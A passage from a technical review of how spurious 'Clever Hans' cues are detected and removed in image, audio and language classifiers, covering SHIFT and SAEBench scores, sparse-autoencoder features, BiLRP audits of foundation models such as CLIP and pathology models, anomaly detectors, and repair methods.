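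Deleting the words, like editing the horse tag out of the training photographs, works only for someone who already knows the cue and where it is. The post attributes the problem to the dataset and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, which seems right. The biographies show that SHIFT can remove a cue carried by a few words, but not whether it can remove one that the model has to compute from a whole text or image.

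Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried related edits to reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B. Switching off features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the demographic associations of names. For stereotypes about education, features chosen by correlation worked better than those chosen by attribution.

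### Spurious Correlation Removal

SAEBench turns SHIFT into an automatic score called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). A program trains one linear classifier on biased data and another to predict the spurious label, such as gender. It switches off the $k$ features with the largest attribution to the second classifier, then measures the first one's accuracy on balanced data without retraining it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists the three accuracies that enter the score,

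$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}},$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracies before and after the edit, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means the edit recovered all the lost accuracy, and 0 means it recovered none. Applying the formula to the SHIFT results before retraining gives $26.6/31.1=0.86$ for Pythia and $8.3/27.3=0.30$ for Gemma. The Gemma repair looks poor by this measure, even though retraining brought it level with the oracle.

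SCR uses labels for the cue to choose which features to switch off, whereas SHIFT relies on a person to choose them. SCR therefore measures how cleanly a dictionary isolates a known cue, but it can't show whether an auditor would have found that cue.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together in a hierarchy, scored best on Gemma-2-2B at the usual levels of sparsity, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than some others. They had no such advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M. For most other designs, larger dictionaries had lower SCR scores. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) similarly reports that SAEs trained end to end had notably lower SCR scores, even though they preserved the language model's predictions about as well. Good reconstruction is therefore a poor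 guide to whether an SAE can isolate a cue.

Later work tried to improve the features themselves. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, look at the dot product between the vector $w_i$ with which the encoder detects a feature and the feature's decoder direction $v_i$. In ordinary SAEs it is close to 1 for many features and close to 0 for many others, which they regard as uninterpretable by-products of training. They force it to be 1 by computing the encoder vector from a freely trained vector $z_i$:

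$$w_i=z_i+\frac{1-z_i\cdot v_i}{\|v_i\|^2}\,v_i.$$

With a dictionary of about 4,000 features, this reduced the share of features that never activate from roughly 20% to almost zero. With 65,000 features, it improved SCR on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary SAEs were slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active at once, and the aligned SAEs were better when more were active.

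*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), an audit of the benchmark by one of its co-authors, casts doubt on how much such differences mean. Scoring the same SAE with different random seeds showed that two single scores must differ by at least 0.031 at $k=10$, and 0.086 at $k=500$, to be distinguishable. The average scores were only 0.17 and 0.35, respectively. On synthetic activations whose true features are known, a dictionary containing those features scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs at $k=10$, and from $k=50$ upwards, better dictionaries tended to score worse. In real language models, SCR at $k=10$ fell during training for two of four SAEs.

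One possible reason is that the score removes a fixed number of features. If one feature captures the cue completely, removing nine more can only do harm. Chanin advises against using SCR. The synthetic features are tidier than those in a real network, but a measure that penalises a perfect dictionary is a poor guide to which of two imperfect ones is better.

SCR has also been hard to transfer to images. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) tried it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The three kinds of vision model in the study, including DINOv2, barely picked up the background cue. This left the denominator of the score close to zero and the result mostly noise, so the researchers dropped SCR.

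### Sparse features in image models

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on every layer of a CLIP model. Typically, 300 to 700 features were active for an image patch, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2. Reading all the features active for an image would therefore take much longer than reading those active for a sentence.

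They also set single features to very high values and measured how CLIP's match with a 5,000-word vocabulary changed. In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features had a clear and specific effect. A sample of a quarter of the features gave control over about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the neurons. These tests show that a feature can affect the output at an extreme value, but not that it does so at its normal strength.

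They tested switching off features as a repair on three tasks: separating hair colour from gender in photographs of celebrities, ignoring the background in Waterbirds, and resisting typographic attacks. In a typographic attack, somebody writes a word such as "tiger" on a picture of something else, and CLIP classifies the picture by that word. Performance improved on all three tasks, most when they edited the middle layers, and the defence against typographic attacks was better than any earlier one. Many watermarks are also text, so the same repair may work on them.

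A language model can also do the human step. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses directions computed from CLIP's weights instead of an SAE. It has GPT-5-mini rate 4,096 of them from 1 to 5 for how strongly their descriptions relate to background or location, then sets those rated 3 or higher to zero. This saves a lot of reading, but the prompt names the cue, so the cue must already be known.

### Aircraft features that mark important regions

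Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared editing a feature with editing the image. The classifier was a ConvNeXt convolutional network fine-tuned to recognise 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy. Its last stage produces 768 activations at each position in a 7 by 7 grid over the image. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on these activations and selected eight features that resembled recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

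For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most. One test blurred each patch and its neighbours, and the other set the feature to zero at every position in the image.

| Edit | Average drop in the correct logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the marked patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches around the marked one | 4.503 | 22.0% |
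| Blur 3 by 3 patches around a random one | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

Sharma concludes that the features locate important evidence but the classifier spreads this evidence over many features and positions. The results are consistent with this, but the two kinds of edit differ greatly in size. Blurring 3 by 3 patches destroys everything in up to 18% of the image, whereas switching off a feature removes one of 8,192. The random regions may also include more sky than the marked ones, which would exaggerate the effect of the marked regions.

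The SAE itself may have spread the evidence further. Sharma averages the squared error over the 768 activations and the penalty over the 8,192 features, then weights the penalty by 0.01. This is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of only about 0.0009 in the loss given earlier. The SAE explained 99.78% of the variance, but a penalty this weak may let many features jointly describe one part.

Given this result, switching off one feature may not be enough to remove a cue. An auditor who zeroes a watermark feature and sees no change might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use the watermark. Blurring or erasing the watermark in the image would be a safer test. SHIFT switched off dozens of features together across many parts of the model, and Sharma suggests trying groups of related features on the aircraft too.

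### Dictionaries that do not depend on the model

The same idea works on the input. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe an image $x$ as a sparse sum of small patterns $d_j$, called atoms. The atoms can come from unsupervised learning, from a mathematical formula or from laboratory measurements. The method, DictXAI, finds the coefficients $\alpha_j$ for each image by minimising

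$$\frac12\Big\|\sum_j\alpha_jd_j-x\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\alpha_j|.$$

This resembles the SAE loss, but a fresh optimisation for each image takes the place of the encoder. Whatever the atoms miss goes into one extra atom, $d_0=x-\sum_j\alpha_jd_j$, so the classifier still receives the original image and its prediction stays the same. LRP then passes relevance from the pixels to the atoms. If $R_i$ is the relevance of pixel $i$, atom $j$ receives

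$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_j\,d_{ji}}{x_i}\,R_i.$$

Because the atoms are patterns in the image, an auditor can delete a cue from the training data, and models trained on the cleaned data won't learn it. Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by adding a watermark to every training image of a 6. They used three kinds: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places and a small signature. They ranked the atoms by how much their relevance overlapped the watermark, subtracted the top-ranked ones from the training images, and trained a new network. In the test set, the watermark was equally common on all digits.

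For the stripe watermark, DictXAI came within 0.7 percentage points of a network trained on clean images. It equalled that network for the dotted line and came within 0.2 points for the signature. It removed between 1.0% and 5.8% of the atoms. Removing wavelet or Fourier components instead distorted the digits, and for the stripe and the dotted line it did no better than leaving the watermark in.

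The experiment gave every method a mask of the watermark's location, so it tests how well a dictionary separates the watermark from the digit but not how well a method finds the cue. The accuracies appear to be the best over all the amounts of removal tried, and an auditor could not choose the best amount without disambiguating data. Ink strokes are also ideal for adding and subtracting patterns. A mannequin's head can vary in size, angle and lighting, and it covers what is behind it, so a dictionary of pixel patterns would probably struggle to remove it.

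### Features that merge or split the cue

An SAE divides activations into features that give a sparse reconstruction, and these may not be the features an auditor needs. Karvonen and colleagues describe one such mismatch, called absorption. Since every pig is a mammal, training can use one fewer active feature by learning a "pig" feature that also covers "mammal" and a "mammal" feature that does not activate for pigs. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" might activate for 95% of the words that start with S and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

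Clever Hans cues create the conditions for this. Suppose every tagged picture in a collection shows a horse, and the tag and the horse each have strength 1 along perpendicular directions. Representing a tagged horse with two separate features gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "tagged horse" feature that points halfway between the two directions has an activation of $\sqrt2$, so its penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. Switching that feature off would remove the horse along with the tag. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features also cause failures in SAEs whose dictionaries are too small.

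The opposite error is splitting, where a large dictionary has separate features for Chinese watermarks, Latin watermarks and signatures, and the auditor has to find them all. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption explain why larger dictionaries often did worse on SCR. The best remedy for the merged tag is to train the SAE on a wider collection of pictures in which tags appear on many kinds of object. These pictures don't need labels.

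### What stays in the reconstruction error

The edit $a'$ preserves the error $\varepsilon(a)$, including any part of the cue that the dictionary did not capture. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues reported that the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. A small tag might account for 0.1% of the variance, so an SAE that explains 99% could miss it entirely. The auditor would then find no feature for it, and the classifier would keep using the tag.

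Discarding the error does not work either. When Marks and colleagues removed it from the language model's main stream of activations, performance collapsed. They instead compute an attribution for the error, just as for a feature. If $\varepsilon(a)\cdot\nabla_am$ is large, a substantial part of the decision depends on something the dictionary does not describe, so inspecting the features cannot rule out Clever Hans behaviour.

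### Misleading labels and simpler probes

The names people give to features are approximate. Sharma's landing-gear feature for the Boeing 737 also responded to engines, and none of the eight selected features matched a single part exactly. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently.

A convincing name for a feature is weak evidence that the model uses that feature as a unit. In one study that Chanin cites, two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features. In another, dictionaries of random features scored as well as trained ones on interpretability, probing and causal editing. The auditor should therefore rely on what happens when they edit the feature.

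Simpler methods also do better than SAEs at many tasks. Chanin cites a comparison in which classifiers built on SAE features did worse than logistic regression on the activations, even with little data, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, reproduced this weakness on synthetic activations in which every concept was built to be a linear direction, so the messiness of real networks can't be the only cause. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several of their benchmark's tasks.

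In those comparisons, the simpler method has labelled examples of the concept. An auditor who has such examples should estimate a CAV or use LEACE. An SAE is more useful before anyone has identified the cue. The auditor can treat a suspicious SAE feature like a SpRAy cluster, as a lead to confirm by editing images.

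## Auditing a pretrained representation before it is used

Marks and colleagues repaired linear classifiers built on language models that others had trained. Many developers now build image classifiers the same way. They download a foundation model, which turns each input $x$ into a representation $\Phi(x)$, a list of numbers, and train only a small classifier on it. Most foundation models are trained without class labels, for example by matching images to captions. An auditor checking one before anyone builds on it has no classes, logits or test accuracy to start from.

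A flaw in the representation can affect the classifiers built on it in two ways. First, the foundation model may suppress a valid feature. If it gives two species of fish the same numbers, no classifier built on it can tell them apart. Second, it may amplify a spurious feature. Suppose a tag changes one number in the representation by 3, while the shape of a horse changes another by 0.5. A linear classifier can raise its "horse" logit by 1 with a weight of 1/3 on the tag or a weight of 2 on the shape. Training usually penalises squared weights, which are 0.11 for the tag and 4 for the shape, so the classifier will rely more on the tag whenever both fit the labels. The same will happen in any other task whose training data link tags with a class. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* therefore describes widely used foundation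 models as a single point of failure.

### Splitting a similarity over pairs of features

Even without a task, an auditor can ask which inputs a model represents as similar, and why. A common measure of similarity is the dot product of the two representations,

$$y(x,x')=\sum_{m=1}^{h}\Phi_m(x)\,\Phi_m(x'),$$

where $h$ is the number of entries. LRP can explain any single number a network computes, including one entry of the representation. It splits $\Phi_m(x)$ into pixel scores $R_i^{(m)}(x)$ that add up to $\Phi_m(x)$. Doing this for both images and multiplying out gives

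$$y(x,x')=\sum_{i,i'}R_{ii'},\qquad R_{ii'}=\sum_{m=1}^{h}R_i^{(m)}(x)\,R_{i'}^{(m)}(x').$$

The score $R_{ii'}$ is the joint contribution to the similarity of pixel $i$ in the first image and pixel $i'$ in the second. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) calls this method BiLRP. The scores add up exactly to the similarity if the network has no biases.

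Eberle and colleagues derive BiLRP from a rule that passes relevance between pairs of neurons:

$$R_{jj'}=\sum_{k,k'}\frac{a_j\rho(w_{jk})}{\sum_l a_l\rho(w_{lk})}\cdot\frac{a_{j'}\rho(w_{j'k'})}{\sum_{l'} a_{l'}\rho(w_{l'k'})}\,R_{kk'},\qquad \rho(w)=w+\gamma w^+.$$

The first fraction depends only on the first image, and the second only on the other image. At the top layer, a pair of entries, one from each image, has relevance only if both have the same index, so the relevance is a sum of $h$ products. The rule turns each product into another product one layer down, and repeating this down to the pixels gives the formula above. An auditor can therefore run ordinary LRP $2h$ times instead of storing scores for all pairs of neurons.

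As an example, take two X-rays with a text annotation of strength 1 on each. The lungs have strength 1 in the first and 2 in the second. One entry of the representation is twice the annotation, and the other is the annotation plus the lungs. The representations are $(2,2)$ and $(2,3)$, and their similarity is 10. BiLRP splits it like this:

| | Annotation in the second X-ray | Lungs in the second X-ray |
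|---|---|---|
| Annotation in the first X-ray | 5 | 2 |
| Lungs in the first X-ray | 1 | 2 |

Half the similarity comes from the two annotations. An ordinary LRP map of the first X-ray would show only the row totals, 7 and 3, and not what each part had matched.

To test BiLRP against known answers, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences. With $\gamma=0$, the method largely found the matching pairs but also produced some false negative scores. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.09 considerably reduced these. They then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, adding a random projection to 100 numbers to save time. The network's representations of neighbouring video frames were very similar, which suggests that it recognises a moving body in different positions. For a footballer taking a corner kick, however, part of the similarity came from the corner flag, and for a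 golfer it came from a small red object in the grass. A single pair of scanned astronomical tables was enough to show that VGG-16 partly matched the tables' borders and did not distinguish their digits.

BiLRP explains one pair at a time, and 3,000 images form about 4.5 million pairs, so the auditor has to choose which to examine. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have applied BiLRP to language models that compare two texts, where it scores pairs of words or word parts. These scores could show whether a model treats two biographies as similar because of the profession or the pronouns. Far less evidence of this kind exists for language models than for image models.

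### Annotated X-rays, truck logos and people holding fish

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024 preprint; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) is the most extensive audit of this kind. One of the models it examined was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. BiLRP showed that the similarity PubMedCLIP computed between X-rays of COVID-19 patients came largely from text annotations on the images. According to BIFOLD, PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP.

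Kauffmann and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representation to detect COVID-19. They combined negative X-rays from NIH with positive and negative ones from a public collection on GitHub. The mean of the accuracies on positive and negative test images was 88.6% overall, but 75.2% on the GitHub images alone. The classifier correctly labelled all 45 negative test images from NIH but labelled 10 of the 25 from GitHub as positive, a false positive rate of 40%. With so few images, the true rate for GitHub could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

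The training data may also have contributed to the problem. As in the dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, an image's source almost determined its label. All 272 positive training images came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from NIH. A rule that recognised only the source would have labelled 94% of the training images correctly, whichever model supplied the representation. Kauffmann and colleagues report no results for a supervised network trained on the same X-rays, so their experiment can't show how much PubMedCLIP added to the problem.

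They compared three foundation models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, with a supervised network on ordinary photographs by training linear classifiers on each network's representation. One task was to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck, and the other was to distinguish 16 classes of fish. All four networks had the same basic architecture.

BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two images of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, a watermark that Anders and colleagues had already noticed in this class. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the images by the trucks themselves. For images of fish, all three foundation models relied on the people holding the fish, with CLIP using their faces and the other two using their bodies.

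To measure the consequences, the researchers pasted a similar logo onto every truck picture. They also used an object detector to separate the fish pictures with people from those without. People appear mostly with certain kinds of fish, so the researchers rebalanced the classes in the pictures with people. The table gives the accuracies.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, all with a logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
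|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The preprint's supplementary text gives accuracies on the original truck pictures that are 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than those in its tables, but the models rank in the same order. The misclassifications confirm that CLIP's classifier used the logo. With logos on all 400 test pictures, it made 78 errors, and in 43 of them it labelled another kind of truck "garbage truck". For the other models, fewer than 15% of the errors were of this type.

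### Training method or training data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come more from the training method than from the data. Their explanation is plausible. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give two random crops of the same picture similar representations, and a person in the middle of the picture is likely to appear in both crops. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so it benefits from reading text and recognising faces.

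The supervised baselines only partly support this conclusion. In the truck test, CLIP differs from the other models in both method and data, because it learned from captioned internet images and they learned from ImageNet. The fish test is a fairer comparison for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learned from the same dataset as the supervised network. On images with people, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins, compared with 2.0 for the supervised network. But the supervised network had already learned from labels for these 16 kinds of fish, so it had more information as well as a different method.

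On fish without people, the supervised network lost 4.3 points, more than any of the foundation models. Its lower group accuracy, 81.9%, is slightly below CLIP's 82.5%. The preprint's main table leaves out the results without people. The rebalancing counts each class as at most ten images, so the score with people reflects the equivalent of at most 160 images, and differences of two or three points mean little. The test gives fairly good evidence that Barlow Twins performs badly on pictures with people, but not that training without labels generally causes more Clever Hans behaviour.

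A better way to separate the two causes is to change one and keep the other fixed. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invisible Shortcuts*, using the faint patterns that camera settings and JPEG compression leave in an image's pixels. People can't normally see these patterns, but the patterns correlate with what the picture shows. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

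Researchers recompressed the whole ImageNet training set with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned each class one combination, applied it to a chosen share of that class's images, and compressed the rest with randomly chosen combinations. They varied this share to make several versions of the dataset and trained the same kind of network on each. The stronger the link between class and compression, the more accurately a linear classifier could predict the compression settings from the network's representation. The classifier also became better at detecting traces that the researchers had not linked to the classes, such as those left by resizing and by different makes of camera.

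To check whether the traces affect recognition, they classified images by their nearest neighbours in the representation. They compared accuracy when only images of the correct class shared the test image's compression with accuracy when only images of wrong classes did. The gap widened as the correlation in the training data grew. They found a similar effect when they used CLIP's method to train networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs that differed in how strongly camera settings correlated with the subject. The method was the same each time, so the data must have caused the difference.

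The training method also affects sensitivity to the traces, which fell sharply when Stojnić and colleagues kept the ordinary ImageNet pictures but randomly altered colours, blurred images and converted some to greyscale during training. A correlation in the data makes a cue useful to the network, and the training method affects how easily the network can use it. The claim that the method matters more than the data therefore does not hold in general.

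### Cues that appear only in the frequencies

A pixel map has no particular place to highlight for a compression trace, just as it has none for a colour cast. The same problem arises in sound recordings, where a single moment means little to a listener. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) solve it in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* by explaining the prediction in terms of frequencies.

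Their method places two extra steps in front of the network. The first converts the input into frequencies and the second converts it back, so the prediction doesn't change. Suppose the conversion back is $x_n=\sum_k B_{nk}\,y_k$, where $y_k$ is the strength of frequency pattern $k$ and $B_{nk}$ its value at point $n$. LRP gives each point a relevance $R_n$, and the basic rule then passes it on to the frequencies:

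$$R_k=\sum_n\frac{B_{nk}\,y_k}{x_n}\,R_n.$$

The shares for each point add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same. This adds one step to the backward pass and requires no retraining. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) derives an equivalent explanation from integrated gradients.

Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network on recordings of spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of "zero". The network still reached about 94% accuracy, but it classified 98% of recordings with added noise as "zero", whatever the digit. In the time domain, the relevance looked much like that of a normal network, except that it also covered the silence before and after the word. In the frequency domain, it was concentrated between 0 and 50 Hz, where the noise was.

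Vielhaben and colleagues also examined a network that classifies heartbeats. For 44.3% of the test recordings, the most relevant frequency was zero, which represents the signal's average. They count this as Clever Hans behaviour because cardiologists look at the shape and duration of the waves. This case is less clear than the one involving noise, because the researchers had padded each heartbeat to a fixed length, so the average may carry some information about the beat's duration.

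### Anomaly detectors that respond to noise

An anomaly detector learns what normal examples look like and gives each new input a score for how unusual it is. Factories use such detectors to find defective products because they have many pictures of good products and few of defective ones. A detector can flag a defective product because of pixels unrelated to the defect, even though there are no labels for a spurious cue to correlate with.

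Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, using pictures in which people had marked the defects. They subtracted the overlap between the explanation and the marked defect from the detector's AUC, with both on a scale of 0 to 100. On wood, one detector had an AUC of 94.7 but an overlap of only 32.1, because its explanation highlighted the grain more than the holes. The difference of 62.6 is not a percentage of Clever Hans behaviour, since a detector that recognises a stripe by its edges would also get a high score if people had marked the whole stripe.

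The wood detector's design explains its error. It estimates how densely the normal images $x_j$ surround the new image $x$, using the score

$$o(x)=-\frac1\gamma\log\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(-\gamma\|x-x_j\|^2\big).$$

When images have many pixels, an image $x$ is nearly the same distance from all the normal images, so its score is close to the average squared distance minus the constant $\log(N)/\gamma$. That average is $\|x-\bar x\|^2$ plus another constant, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the normal images. The detector in effect measures the difference from an average picture, and every piece of wood has a grain that the average lacks. More pictures of good wood would not change this. Averaging the standardised scores of three differently designed detectors reduced the mismatch, although the best single detector still had a higher AUC.

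In the 2024 preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues studied a related detector, D2Neighbors, which scores an image by its squared distance to the nearest normal images. They used five kinds of product on which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. Its pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, with some relevance in the background. To find out what the background contributed, they added a virtual layer based on the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns $v_k$. These patterns are perpendicular and have length one, so

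$$\|x-u\|^2=\sum_k\big(v_k^\top(x-u)\big)^2,$$

and each frequency has its own share of the distance to a normal image $u$. The real defects lay mostly in the middle frequencies. Much of the background relevance lay in the high ones, which contained wood grain, specks on pills and the bristles of toothbrushes.

Cleaner pictures can therefore make this detector miss defects. Suppose noise contributes 4 to the squared distance, 2 from the new picture and 2 from the stored one, and a defect adds 6. Good products then score 4 and defective ones score 10, so a threshold of 9 separates them. If new camera software removes the noise from new pictures, defective products score 8 and pass inspection.

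Kauffmann and colleagues produced this effect by changing how they shrank the images. The original method picked individual pixels, while the new one smoothed the image first, a step known as antialiasing. After this change, the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct. The last two columns are for detectors that blur the image first, both in training and in use.

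| Detector | Original resizing | Antialiased | Original, with blur | Antialiased, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Fourth powers give more weight to the largest differences, which are more likely to be defects, while absolute differences let small ones add up across the whole picture. PatchCore, a more advanced detector, compares the features of a pretrained network, so it also depends on what that network preserves. Its F1 score on toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

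The blur works well here because these defects are visible at middle frequencies. It would be a poor choice for a product whose defects are hairline cracks. Part of the loss may also come from an outdated threshold. In the worked example, the good product's score falls to 2, so a new threshold of 5 would separate the two products again. But a factory has to notice the problem before it can reset the threshold, and it may need examples of defects to choose the new value.

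### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, and hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan them. Developers have trained foundation models on very large collections of scans from many hospitals, partly in the hope that this variety would make the differences harmless. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine of these models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* and found that it had not.

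They first trained linear classifiers to identify the source of a small image patch from its representation. The classifiers were almost perfect on breast-cancer data from two Dutch hospitals, and over 90% accurate for most models on lung-cancer tissue from five sources. The usual remedy is to adjust the colours of all images to a common standard, but accuracy was still above 97% on the Dutch data and above 80% on the lung data for most models after this adjustment.

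To test whether tumour detectors would use this information, Kömen and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 patches from the two Dutch hospitals. In the most extreme set, all the cancer patches came from one hospital and all the normal ones from the other. The test set reversed this, so a detector that relied on the hospital would fail. When the training data were balanced, accuracy was above 90%. In the extreme case, it fell below the 50% expected from guessing, and standardising the colours raised it, but not to 50%.

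The newer models generally contained more information about the hospital, but tumour detectors built on them were slightly more accurate when the training data were only moderately unbalanced. How well a linear classifier can predict the hospital from a representation is therefore a poor measure of risk on its own, because the same representation may also make the tumour easy to recognise.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index that measures whether an image's nearest neighbours in the representation more often share its cancer type or its hospital. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, which means that cancer type matters more than hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later study by Kömen's group that scored 20 models between 0.463 and 0.877 and found none fully robust. Models trained on more data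 tended to score higher. A newer measure, from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), ranked 20 models in much the same order on different datasets, so public rankings can offer some guidance in choosing a model.

These audits don't require a classifier trained for the diagnosis, but they do require a record of which hospital each image came from. The reversed test also requires images of both cancerous and normal tissue from each hospital. A badly collected dataset lacks these images, which are needed to separate the effect of the hospital from that of the disease.

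### Repairing the shared model

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by removing the channels in an early layer that respond most strongly to text. With five channels removed, accuracy on trucks was 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% on those with pasted logos, so the logos had almost no effect. Removing one channel raised accuracy on the pictures with logos to only 83.8%, and removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% on both sets. Accuracy on the original pictures hardly changed between one and ten channels, so the number to remove had to be chosen using the pictures with logos. They did not report a repair for PubMedCLIP or for the reliance on people in fish pictures.

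In the transformer versions of CLIP, an auditor can act on attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Before a final normalisation, the image's representation is a sum

$$z(x)=z_0(x)+\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h}(x),$$

where $c_{l,h}(x)$ is the contribution of attention head $h$ in layer $l$ and $z_0(x)$ collects the rest. Replacing one contribution with its average over many images removes what that head adds directly for this image. Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) ablated heads that carry location, and Hufe and colleagues (2025) ablated heads that carry written text. Like the edits to CLIP with sparse autoencoders, this works best if a few units carry the cue and little else. Editing the sum alone also leaves whatever the head has already passed to later layers.

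Stojnić and colleagues leave the foundation model unchanged and add one linear layer after it. They train this layer to prevent a classifier from predicting the JPEG settings, while keeping the new representation close to the old one. The layer made a range of models, including CLIP, less sensitive to compression and to other traces. Recognition of ordinary images stayed the same or improved slightly. On altered or unusual pictures, the most sensitive models often improved, while DINOv2, which was less sensitive to begin with, sometimes got worse. Training the layer required labels for the JPEG settings, which the researchers already had because they had compressed the images themselves.

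Fine-tuning the whole model can change more. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology models, and the average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's representations of breast-cancer patches had clustered by hospital, but after fine-tuning they clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer. None of the five hospitals in that test had contributed to the fine-tuning, which makes the result more convincing. Average performance on 63 diagnostic and prognostic tasks also rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.6. But the gains were uneven, and the older Phikon model's index on the breast-cancer data rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Filiot and colleagues work for the company that publishes two of the fine-tuned models, so an outside test would be valuable.

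### Repairing each classifier instead

The main argument for repairing the shared model is that one repair can protect every classifier later built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that developers would otherwise have to repeat the work for each new task. Repairing the shared model is also the only option when it has suppressed a valid feature. Even if a developer stops a classifier from using people as a cue for fish, the classifier can't use differences between fish that the representation has lost.

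The argument against repairing a general model is that whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Text is a poor reason to call something a garbage truck, but the word "police" is good evidence for a police van. Even camera traces have a valid use. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks most sensitive to them were better at detecting AI-generated images. Someone who repairs a general model has to guess how others will use it, whereas a developer who repairs one classifier knows the task, can ask a specialist what counts as evidence, and can balance the training data.

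Changing a foundation model also changes the features that existing classifiers receive, so their developers have to retrain and retest them, and some developers will keep using the old model. Adding a linear layer instead is a useful compromise because developers can adopt it for one task at a time.

There is a strong case for repairing a shared pathology model, since the make of the scanner is hardly ever evidence of disease. With a general model such as CLIP, it is better to leave text in the representation and remove it only for tasks where it is spurious. Either way, a developer should still test the finished classifier, because its own training data can link a harmless trace to a class. In the COVID-19 experiment, for example, almost all the negative X-rays came from one source, which a better foundation model would not have changed.

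## Checking whether a repair worked

A repaired classifier should depend less on the cue, still do well on images that never contained it, and not have picked up another cue instead. A cleaner attribution map is poor evidence of any of this, as Dreyer and colleagues' repairs for the timestamp cue showed.

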